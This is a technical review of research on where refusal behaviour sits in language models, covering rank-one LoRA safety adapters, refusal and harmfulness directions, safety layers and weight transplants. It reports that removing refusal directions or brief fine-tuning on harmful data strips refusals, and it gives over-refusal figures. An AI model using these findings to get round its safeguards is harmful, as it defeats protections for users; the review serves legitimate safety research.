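# Rank-one LoRA safety updates in middle MLP layers: can refusal be localised and isolated from general capability?

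## Refusals, rank-one updates and the meaning of "localised"

Refusal localisation is the study of which parts of a large language model cause it to decline harmful requests. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of ordinary text, then train it on far less material to follow instructions and decline some of them. A model that has had this second stage of training is called safety-aligned, or aligned for short. In this report, a refusal is a response in which the model explicitly declines a request because it is harmful.

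Safety training can lower a model's scores on mathematics, science and coding, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. Researchers therefore want to know whether refusal occupies a small part of the network that a developer could change alone. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that a very small change to the middle third of a reasoning model's layers was nearly enough to make it safe, with little loss of reasoning ability. Whether such a result shows that refusal is in those layers depends on the meaning of "localised", a word researchers use for several different findings.

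### How training produces refusals

The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a written refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. For a request x and a refusal with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training program computes

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum is large when the model gives the tokens of the refusal a low probability. The program shifts the weights slightly to lower the sum, and repeats this over the dataset until a refusal is the likely continuation of a harmful request. Xue and Mirzasoleiman use the DirectRefusal dataset, in which every response is a one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by the refusal. Other datasets are more varied. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) studies RealSafe-R1-7B, whose safety training used roughly 10,000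 direct harmful queries and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to get round a refusal.

The loss covers only the examples in the dataset. If all of them are harmful requests, training can lower the loss by making the model refuse only harmful requests or by making it refuse nearly everything. Nothing in the formula favours the first outcome or preserves the model's other abilities. Both omissions show up later as measured side effects.

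### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The example here is the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran their finest-grained experiments on a model with that architecture. This architecture has 48 layers, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

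For every token the network carries a running vector, the residual stream, which in this model has 5,120 entries. Each layer adds two things to it:

h ← h + Attention(norm(h))
h ← h + MLP(norm(h))

The norm step rescales the vector before each block uses it, an arrangement that the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) lists as pre-normalisation. Attention is the only step in which information passes between tokens. It has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each token separately and has three:

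MLP(x) = W_down [ s(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

Here x is the rescaled residual vector, s is a smooth function, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The up projection turns 5,120 numbers into 13,824. The gate projection produces another 13,824, which pass through s and then scale the up values. The down projection returns the result to 5,120 numbers so that the layer can add it to the residual stream. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives these two widths for the coding version of the model, which uses the Qwen2.5 architecture, and *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) lists the same pair for the general version.

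Each of the three MLP matrices therefore holds 5,120 × 13,824 = 70,778,880 weights, for a total of about 212 million per layer. The four attention matrices in the same layer hold about 63 million. Any comparison between "the MLP" and "attention" thus also compares a large part of the network with a smaller one.

### What a rank-one update can do

Full fine-tuning leaves every one of those weights free to move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change to a simple form. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced it, rests on the hypothesis that the weight change a new task needs has a low "intrinsic rank", so that a product of two thin matrices can express it:

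W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r far smaller than either d or k. The constant α sets the scale. Training updates only A and B, leaving W frozen. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which A starts with small random values and B with zeros, so the adapter contributes nothing at first; after training, the developer can add the product into W, and the resulting model needs no more compute to run than the original. A LoRA update trained to make a model refuse is one kind of safety adapter, a small and separable weight change with that purpose.

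The smallest possible rank is one. B is then a single column b and A a single row a, and the formula becomes

W′x = Wx + α b (a·x)

The product a·x is a single number that measures how far the input x points along a. The update multiplies the vector b by this number and adds the result to the layer's original output. If x is at right angles to a, the product is zero and the output doesn't change, whatever b is. A safety adapter could therefore, in principle, affect only harmful requests if a lined up with something that they share and harmless text lacks, though training would still have to find such a vector.

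For one up projection of the 14-billion-parameter model, a has 5,120 entries and b has 13,824. The update therefore has 18,944 trained numbers, about 1/3,700 of the roughly 70.8 million in the matrix. Adapting the up projections of sixteen layers means training 303,104 numbers, about 0.002 per cent of the model.

These figures count free parameters. A rank-one update can still change every weight in the matrix, because the entry in row i and column j moves by α·bᵢ·aⱼ. Low rank does not limit the size of the change either, since training can make b longer without raising the rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman use α = 16, which multiplies a rank-one update by 16.

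There is a further complication with the up projection in particular. Its output is the 13,824-wide vector inside the MLP, and b lives there, outside the residual stream. Substituting the update into the MLP formula shows what reaches the stream:

MLP′(x) = MLP(x) + α (a·x) · W_down [ s(W_gate x) ⊙ b ]

Because the gate values depend on x, a rank-one update to an up projection generally changes the layer's output in different directions for different tokens. A rank-one update to a down projection would add only multiples of one fixed vector. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that rank one is enough because earlier work traced refusal to a single direction in the model's internal representations. That explanation may be right, but it does not follow from the algebra, and sixteen such updates in succession can do much more than one.

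### Six claims under one word

"Refusal is localised" can mean any of the first four claims below. It often appears alongside two other claims, that the change is isolated and that it lasts.

| Claim | What it asserts | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The internal state at some layer distinguishes harmful from harmless requests | Fit a simple classifier to the activations there |
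| Steerable | Changing the internal state at that place changes whether the model refuses | Add, remove or replace activations while the model runs |
| Transferable | The weights at that place carry refusal into another model | Copy them from an aligned model into a matching unaligned one |
| Trainable | Training only that place is enough | Freeze everything else and fine-tune |
| Isolated | The change spares general capability, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to safety | Compare scores on mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following |
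| Durable | The refusals survive later changes to the model | Fine-tune or merge the model afterwards and measure again |

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and there are actual cases in which they come apart.

A model can represent that a prompt is harmful without refusing it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fitted linear classifiers to the activations of three aligned models and their never-aligned base models. Each classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers scored 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned models and 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models. A classifier given only the words of the prompts scored 0.834 to 0.846. Most of the signal these classifiers detect therefore exists before any safety training, and some of it is vocabulary.

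Steering results are ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues also took models that had lost their refusals and, at a single layer, replaced the entire internal state with that of the intact original. The refusals came back when the replacement was made beyond a certain depth. The state at layer 17 contains the results of everything up to layer 17, so success there shows only that the necessary information has arrived by then, not that layer 17, or any particular layer below it, is the place to train.

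Work on factual knowledge provides the clearest precedent for distinguishing these. *Causal tracing* is a technique for finding where a network represents a fact, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that its results do not indicate which layer to edit in order to alter that fact. An edit at one layer can override information at another. This result may not carry over to refusals, but it means we cannot simply assume that a behaviour should be changed where it is found.

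Transplants move weights, so they test something closer to what a developer wants. In both pairs of models that Zong and colleagues tried, copying the MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights, though the MLP transplant is also larger, as the arithmetic above suggests. Copying finished weights also doesn't show whether training the MLP weights alone would have produced them. The transplant sometimes carried over refusals of harmless prompts too. With the MLP weights of RealSafe-R1-7B, the recipient model refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts, whereas with the attention weights it refused none. These were all prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered, so 11 in 30 is not a rate for ordinary use. In the second pair, no refusals of harmless prompts carried over, but there were only five prompts to test.

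A successful training run in a few layers shows that those layers are sufficient, but not that they are special. Many other parts of the network might work equally well, and checking this requires repeating the run there. Even that comparison may measure something other than refusal alone. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prefer middle layers to early or late ones based on the trade-off between safety and reasoning, which mixes the claim that refusal can be trained in those layers with the claim that it can be isolated from general capability.

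Durability differs most from the other senses of "localised". Lee and colleagues froze the layers up to the depth at which refusals had come back, then fine-tuned the remaining layers on harmful data. With enough of this data, the refusals disappeared in all six models through changes in the unfrozen layers. The localisation was reproducible, but freezing the layers it identified was not enough to preserve the refusals.

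### Three measures, and why they disagree

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model explicitly declines. Lee and colleagues count a response as a refusal when its first 400 characters match a fixed list of phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I must decline", and the text passes a statistical test for coherence. Zong and colleagues inspect every answer by hand. Over-refusal is refusal of a harmless request. Test sets for it, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, consist of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones or are otherwise likely to trigger a refusal.

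The unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge rates harmful. The judge is usually another model, and both Lee and colleagues and Xue and Mirzasoleiman use Llama-Guard-3-8B. Xue and Mirzasoleiman define their "safety score" as the proportion of responses judged harmful, but their plots and discussion treat a higher score as safer. Their results make sense only if the score is the proportion judged safe.

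The refusal rate can differ from one minus the unsafe rate. Lee and colleagues compared the two measures on 91,090 responses to harmful requests and found that they disagreed on 9,653, or about 11%. In 8,917 of those cases, the judge rated the response safe even though it contained no recognisable refusal. For example, one model, asked to teach people cyberbullying, replied that it is best to be respectful and kind. The other 736 responses matched a refusal phrase, but the judge rated them unsafe.

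The choice between refusal rate and unsafe rate can change the verdict on an experiment. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one 13-billion-parameter model on harmful data, it refused at most 2 per cent of harmful requests afterwards, whether or not they had held part of the network fixed. Judged by refusals alone, this protection was useless, but it lowered the unsafe rate from 89 to 95 per cent to between 23 and 63 per cent. Over-refusal can also change the verdict. One attempted repair in the same study raised refusals of harmful requests to 98 per cent, but the repaired model also refused 66 per cent of harmless ones.

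Refusals can also distort capability scores. The standard code for two programming tests starts the model's answer with a line announcing a working Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that line because it pushed their fully fine-tuned models into writing code when they would otherwise often have refused. Some of the safety tax on coding may therefore be over-refusal rather than lost programming ability, and a pass rate cannot distinguish the two.

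## Harmfulness and refusal directions in the middle layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their rank-one result by citing work on single directions. That work measures activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, and mostly leaves the weights unchanged, so its evidence supports the readable and steerable claims. Several groups have found relevant signals in the activations near the middle of the network, although they disagree about which layers count as the middle. Some of these signals track harmful content, while others track the decision to refuse.

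### Difference in means

Most of these studies start from the same calculation. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and averages the results. The researcher then does the same for harmless prompts and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose the residual stream had two entries instead of several thousand. Two harmful prompts produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless prompts produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with this unit vector measures how far the activation lies along the direction. It is 7.2 and 6.8 for the harmful prompts and 2.2 and 1.8 for the harmless ones, so a threshold of 4.5 separates them.

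To test whether r can also steer refusal, the researcher adds it to the activation of a harmless prompt while the model runs. Here (1, 2) becomes (4, 6), the same activation that one of the harmful prompts produced. If the later layers then generate a refusal, r affects refusal as well as marking the prompts that receive one. In a real model, adding r to the harmless activations makes only their average match the harmful average, and individual prompts remain scattered around it.

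The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are longer, or more often begin with "Write", r includes those differences too. A successful steering test shows that something in r affects refusal, but not which part.

Each layer and token position gives a different r, so researchers have to choose one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took their candidates from the fixed tokens that a chat template places after the user's instruction. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference in their activations between prompts must come from the instruction, through attention. Five such tokens in a 32-layer model give 160 candidates.

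Arditi and colleagues computed the candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then compared them on 32 more of each. They approximated refusal by the log-odds that the reply begins with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They kept a candidate if adding it made refusal of harmless prompts more likely than not, and if removing it hardly changed the model's predictions on those prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might simply represent the word "I". Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal had the largest effect on refusal.

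### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues applied this procedure to 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In ten of them, the chosen direction came from the middle third of the network. The three exceptions are the three largest models: layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, layer 25 of 80 in Llama-3 70B, and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The selection rule partly explains why no very late layers were chosen. The rule also always selects a single layer, so its choice doesn't show that neighbouring layers would have failed.

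The main test added the direction at its layer, at every token position, for 100 harmless instructions. The models then refused these as well. Asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The strength of the effect varied greatly between models. In the selection stage, the chosen vector produced log-odds of refusal of 7.7 for Llama-3 8B but only 0.1, barely better than even, for Llama-3 70B. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests.

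A steered model refuses even to discuss yoga because steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt is. A rank-one weight update can be more selective, but only if its input direction responds to harmful requests and little else. The steering test is evidence that a suitable output direction exists in the residual stream, but it provides no evidence about the input direction.

### How Li and colleagues locate the safety layers

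A separate line of work looks for a band of layers rather than a vector. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, start from the last token of the prompt. It belongs to the template, so its vector is identical for all prompts when it enters the network, and any divergence between prompts must arise in the layers. For each layer k they compute

gap(k) = average of [angle(normal, malicious) − angle(normal, another normal)]

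using 100 prompts of each type and 500 random draws. The gap is close to zero in the first few layers, opens somewhere in the middle, widens quickly and levels off. The stretch from its appearance to the first levelling-off is their initial estimate of the safety layers.

They then adjust the boundaries by multiplying all the weights in a candidate band by a constant near 1 and counting how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model refuses. The unmodified Llama-2-7B-chat refused 169. With layers 9 to 12 scaled up by 15 per cent, it refused 187. Extending the band to layer 14 raised the count to 237, and extending it further lowered the count. Moving the lower end down to layer 6 raised it to 297, but including layer 5 cut it to 189. The band for this model is therefore layers 6 to 14. For Phi-3-mini, scaling the weights down gave the same band as scaling them up.

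Li and colleagues studied four models, three of which are also among the thirteen that Arditi and colleagues studied, which allows a comparison. Layer numbers start at zero.

| Model | Layers in total | Safety layers | Layer of the chosen refusal direction | Layers wholly in the middle third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 12 | 11–20 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 14 | 11–20 |
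| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 | 10 | 6–11 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | not tested | 11–20 |

In each case, the refusal direction comes from a layer at or near the upper end of the band. This is consistent with the band building up a signal that is complete by its end. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the middle third of the layers, but the bands of the two Llama models lie mostly before it, so "middle layers" can refer to largely different layers in different papers.

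Li and colleagues describe the safety layers as the part of the model that detects malicious requests, but they set the boundaries by maximising refusals of harmless ones. Amplifying the band also increases refusals of harmful requests. Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B by 1.2 cut the number of malicious prompts it was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. Since the band makes the model refuse more of both kinds of request, it is not quite a detector of malicious ones. Li and colleagues also found no gap in the pretrained versions of three of the models and concluded that alignment creates the safety layers. But the classifiers of Lee and colleagues do separate harmful from harmless prompts in never-aligned models, so the missing gap probably means that the difference there is too small to affect an average angle.

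### Separating harm from refusal

Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two sets mixes harmfulness with refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They did this in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at two token positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template.

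At the last instruction token, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the template token, again using the difference in means. On Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

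Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94 per cent of them, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it refused 100 per cent. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction.

To show that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged,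 because a vector that makes negative replies more likely would produce "No" whatever the assessment.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a jailbreak detector. It caught 75 per cent of the persuasively worded jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content, caught 17.8 per cent. On jailbreaks that used a fixed prompt template, the detector caught 53.5 per cent and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4 per cent.

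These results suggest that the missing input direction could be harmfulness, so that a rank-one update reads harmfulness and writes refusal. The different token positions complicate this, because an MLP handles each token separately. If an MLP adapter responds to harmfulness at the last instruction token, attention in later layers has to carry its output to the template tokens where the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, such as one kind of crime and another, while refusal directions are more alike. The input side may therefore be the harder part of a rank-one update, because one vector has to respond to many kinds of harmful request. That is possible if the harmfulness directions point roughly the same way, which isn't guaranteed.

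### Training the two signals together

The harmfulness and refusal directions are more distinct at some layers than at others. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaks near layer 12 and falls through the late layers, from about layer 20 to layer 28.

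Four measurements in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models point to similar layers: the safety band spans layers 6 to 12, steering works best at layers 9 and 11, the selected refusal direction is at layer 12, and harm and refusal align most closely near layer 12. These results are not fully independent, because three of the four studies use difference in means and take harmful prompts from AdvBench.

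Chua and colleagues also computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the model's replies, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens. In some successful jailbreaks the harmfulness signal was low while the model read the prompt and rose once it began to write a harmful answer. By then the model had already started to comply. Their training method, HARC, aims to make both signals rise together on harmful inputs. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt the loss is

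max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Each term falls to zero once its cosine reaches the margin m. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both cosines to zero or below. A matching pair of losses applies to the reply. Two further terms train the model on written refusals and keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. The two signals rise together because the same prompts train both. These sums don't make one cosine depend on the other, although the method's full name is Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling.

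The training program applies the loss at layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are far apart but each is similar to its counterpart in the reply. These are layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The program trains LoRA adapters on the attention and MLP matrices, and it recomputes the directions every 200 steps because training shifts them.

Chua and colleagues compared the result with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The unsafe rate here is the average over four kinds of jailbreak prompt. XSTest and CoCoNot measure over-refusal, and the last column is the average score on five capability tests.

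| Model | Unsafe rate | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 71.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 63.0 |
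| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 71.7 |

HARC did better than supervised fine-tuning on every measure in the table, especially over-refusal. The comparison does not show how much of this comes from the two directions, because HARC also has the term that keeps predictions on harmless prompts from changing, which the fine-tuned baseline lacked. That term could account for a good part of the lower over-refusal and preserved capability.

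The gains varied across jailbreaks. When requests were hidden in code, Llama still gave harmful answers 29 per cent of the time, down from 35 per cent. Chua and colleagues attribute the small improvement to such prompts producing almost none of either signal, which leaves the loss with little to amplify. Further fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

In HARC, the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly aligned at layer 12, which may help a small update there because one change would raise both signals. But HARC's method worked with a loss at layers 25 to 28, well past the middle third, so harmfulness and refusal can also be trained at depths where they are less closely aligned.

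### Refusal has more than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that refusal depends on a single direction. They freeze the model and find a vector by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. The search rewards vectors that produce refusals when added and weaken them when removed, and penalises side effects on harmless prompts. On XSTest, the resulting vectors gave a better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones than difference in means did.

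They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. A concept cone is the set of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

where the b vectors are at right angles to one another. The restriction on λ matters because a negative coefficient could cancel the effect of another vector. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions whose members influence refusal. The weakest members became less effective as they added dimensions, most quickly in small models.

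Vectors at right angles may still interact. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers, because the network's non-linear steps mix them. They therefore searched for directions where removing one leaves the others' presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several, though each new one had less effect than the last. They acknowledge as a limitation that they trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. The directions may therefore be less distinct than they appear.

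A later study, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), narrows the disagreement. It computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks the ability or the request is too vague. The directions differ, with those for safety and content policy closer to one another than to the rest. But steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The study attributes this to a core of internal features shared by all categories, plus features specific to each category that affect how the refusal is phrased.

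Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that rank-one training is enough because refusal is one-dimensional. These findings contradict that premise, but they don't weaken the result. Removing refusal may require suppressing every direction that can cause it, but producing refusal requires only one direction that works, and a cone contains infinitely many. A rank-one update could therefore be enough even if refusal is not one-dimensional, and having several usable directions may make it easier for the update to find one.

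### From activations to weights

None of the directions above shows which weights produce it. In HARC, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose in the trained band of Llama and stayed high in layers 29 to 31, where training had applied no coupling loss. Those layers received a residual stream that had already been altered. Someone who examined only the finished model could find the new alignment at layer 30 and wrongly conclude that the weights there had created it. The same problem arises within the trained band, because a loss measured at layer 25 can also change adapters in earlier layers.

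Behaviour can also change while the signal stays nearly the same. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal on those requests hardly changed, and the refusal signal was similarly stable. These measurements, taken on the prompt, therefore did not show what the training had altered.

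Li and colleagues copied the weights of the first half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including its safety layers, into the unaligned base model and asked the resulting hybrid 100 malicious questions. They scored the replies for coherence and detail but did not report a refusal rate. The hybrid averaged 2.03 out of 5, compared with 1.88 for the base model.

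## Moving aligned weights into an unaligned model

Li and colleagues left open whether refusals had transferred to their hybrid model with the weights. Zong and colleagues counted refusals after transplanting weights from a safety-trained donor model into a recipient with the same architecture but no safety training.

### The transplant

For each weight matrix, the hybrid uses either the recipient's version or the donor's:

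W_hybrid = W_recipient + m (W_donor − W_recipient), with m equal to 0 or 1

Setting m to 1 adds the entire difference between the two models in that matrix, whatever its rank. A transplant can therefore show where the donor's changes matter, but not whether a rank-one change in the same place would be enough.

Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models. In the first, the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B and the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the 28-layer reasoning model from which the donor was fine-tuned. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a single pass of fine-tuning over 15,000 refusals, with reasoning, written by the larger DeepSeek-R1 model. At 128 examples per update, that is about 117 updates. The two models' weights differ only because of this safety training.

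Results from the second pair are harder to interpret. The donor, saferlhf_ultra_sft, is a fine-tuned version of the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Zong and colleagues name the recipient only as Llama-3.1-8B. If that means the pretrained model, the two differ by the instruct variant's instruction training as well as the later training on safety data. The instruct variant is also already fairly safe, with an unsafe rate of 10.2 per cent on harmful English prompts in Shin and Hwang's *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026). A transplant in this pair may therefore restore refusals partly by making the recipient behave like a chat model.

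The harmful prompts come from the benchmarks TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. The first two pair harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, and a fourth benchmark, OR-Bench, supplies only harmless prompts. From each harmful set, Zong and colleagues kept up to 30 prompts that the donor had refused and the recipient had answered. In a full set of 30, the recipient starts at 0 refusals and the donor at 30, so a count of 19 means that the transplant recovered 19 of the 30 refusals.

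The starting point of 0 is approximate. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a model may answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. Zhang and colleagues found that the first recipient already refuses 35.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Zong and colleagues do not report a second run of the unmodified recipients on the filtered prompts, which would have shown how many refusals appear without any transplant.

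### MLP weights against attention weights

The counts below are refusals out of 30 harmful prompts. In the last five rows, Zong and colleagues copied whole layers, with both attention and MLP weights.

| Weights copied | Pair 1: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Pair 2: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
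| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First half | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Zong and colleagues repeated the test in the first pair with 100 new prompts, filtered in the same way, and the MLP again produced more refusals, 61 against 8. They moved the gate, up and down projections together, so their result does not separate the effect of the up projection from that of the other two, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman's training experiments do.

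The MLP's larger size may account for much of the gap. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the attention matrices of all 28 layers hold about 0.8 billion weights, roughly as many as the MLP matrices of just four layers. Zong and colleagues also copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, which allows a fairer comparison. On the 100 prompts, single blocks recovered between 4 and 13 refusals, while attention recovered 8. Attention also did about as well as a typical block on the 30-prompt sets. The transplants therefore show that the MLP as a whole carries more refusal than attention as a whole, but they don't show that it carries more per weight.

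Better evidence for a special role of the MLP comes from activations. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, took the residual stream just before and just after each attention or MLP step and used the model's output matrix to see which words it favoured. They then calculated

score = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

The change in this score across a step measures how strongly the step pushes towards refusal. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones removes any push that applies to every prompt. Weng and colleagues calculated this difference for 18 pairs of base and instruct models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 18 instruct models, the MLP steps combined pushed harder towards refusal than the attention steps.

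Weng and colleagues compared the refusal words with 16 matched sets of control words to check that MLPs do not simply push harder towards all words. The MLP push towards refusal words was 1.10 times the push towards control words in the base models and 4.20 times in the instruct models. The ratio for attention rose from 0.77 to 1.63. Attention did more than the MLPs to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, especially in the early layers, so the harmfulness signal that an MLP adapter needs may already be in its input.

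### Layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues next copied each four-layer MLP block on its own.

| Layers | 0–3 | 4–7 | 8–11 | 12–15 | 16–19 | 20–23 | 24–27 | 28–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, TwinPrompt | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Pair 1, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Pair 1, AdvBench | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Pair 2, TwinPrompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
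| Pair 2, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 2, AdvBench | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zong and colleagues then ran a greedy search. They started from the recipient and, at each step, added whichever remaining block produced the most refusals, until none was left. They broke ties by choosing the block that produced more safe answers of other kinds. They searched separately for each pair and each harmful benchmark, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches.

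The counts behind this result are close. Layers 8 to 11 led by a single refusal in four of the searches and won the two SGXSTest searches on the tie-break. Every search ends with all the MLP blocks in place, so the three searches in the first pair end with identical models. Yet Zong and colleagues recorded 3, 3 and 6 refusals of 30 harmless OR-Bench prompts for these models. A lead of one refusal is well within that chance variation.

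Still, layers 8 to 11 are probably somewhat better than the other blocks. If every block were equally good and each search picked one at random, all six searches would agree about once in 25,000 tries. Layers 8 to 11 also came first in the 100-prompt check, with 13 refusals, although layers 20 to 23 had 11. However, layers 8 to 11 are far from sufficient, since alone they recovered 13 of 100 refusals in the first pair and 3 of 90 in the second.

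Zong and colleagues also tested the four layers separately in the first pair and singled out layer 8, which did best on all three benchmarks, again by one refusal each time. Combinations of these layers gave erratic results. Layers 8 and 10 together recovered 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, as many as the whole block, but none on SGXSTest, where layer 8 alone had recovered 5.

It is also debatable whether layers 8 to 11 are the middle of the network. Only layers 10 and 11 lie wholly in the middle third of a 28-layer model, and only layer 11 does in a 32-layer one. All four are inside the band of layers 6 to 12 that Li and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B. Zong and colleagues recovered only 8 refusals on the 100 prompts by copying the five "middle" layers whole, the same number as with the first or last five, but they do not list which layers they counted as middle. Five layers centred on the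 midpoint would start at layer 11 or later and so miss most or all of layers 8 to 11. The low recovery is therefore stronger evidence against the centre of the network than against that block.

The two pairs also differ in which half of the network recovered more refusals. In the first pair, the second half recovered 44 of 100 refusals and the first half only 24, although the first half contains layers 8 to 11. In the second pair, nearly all the recovery came from the first half.

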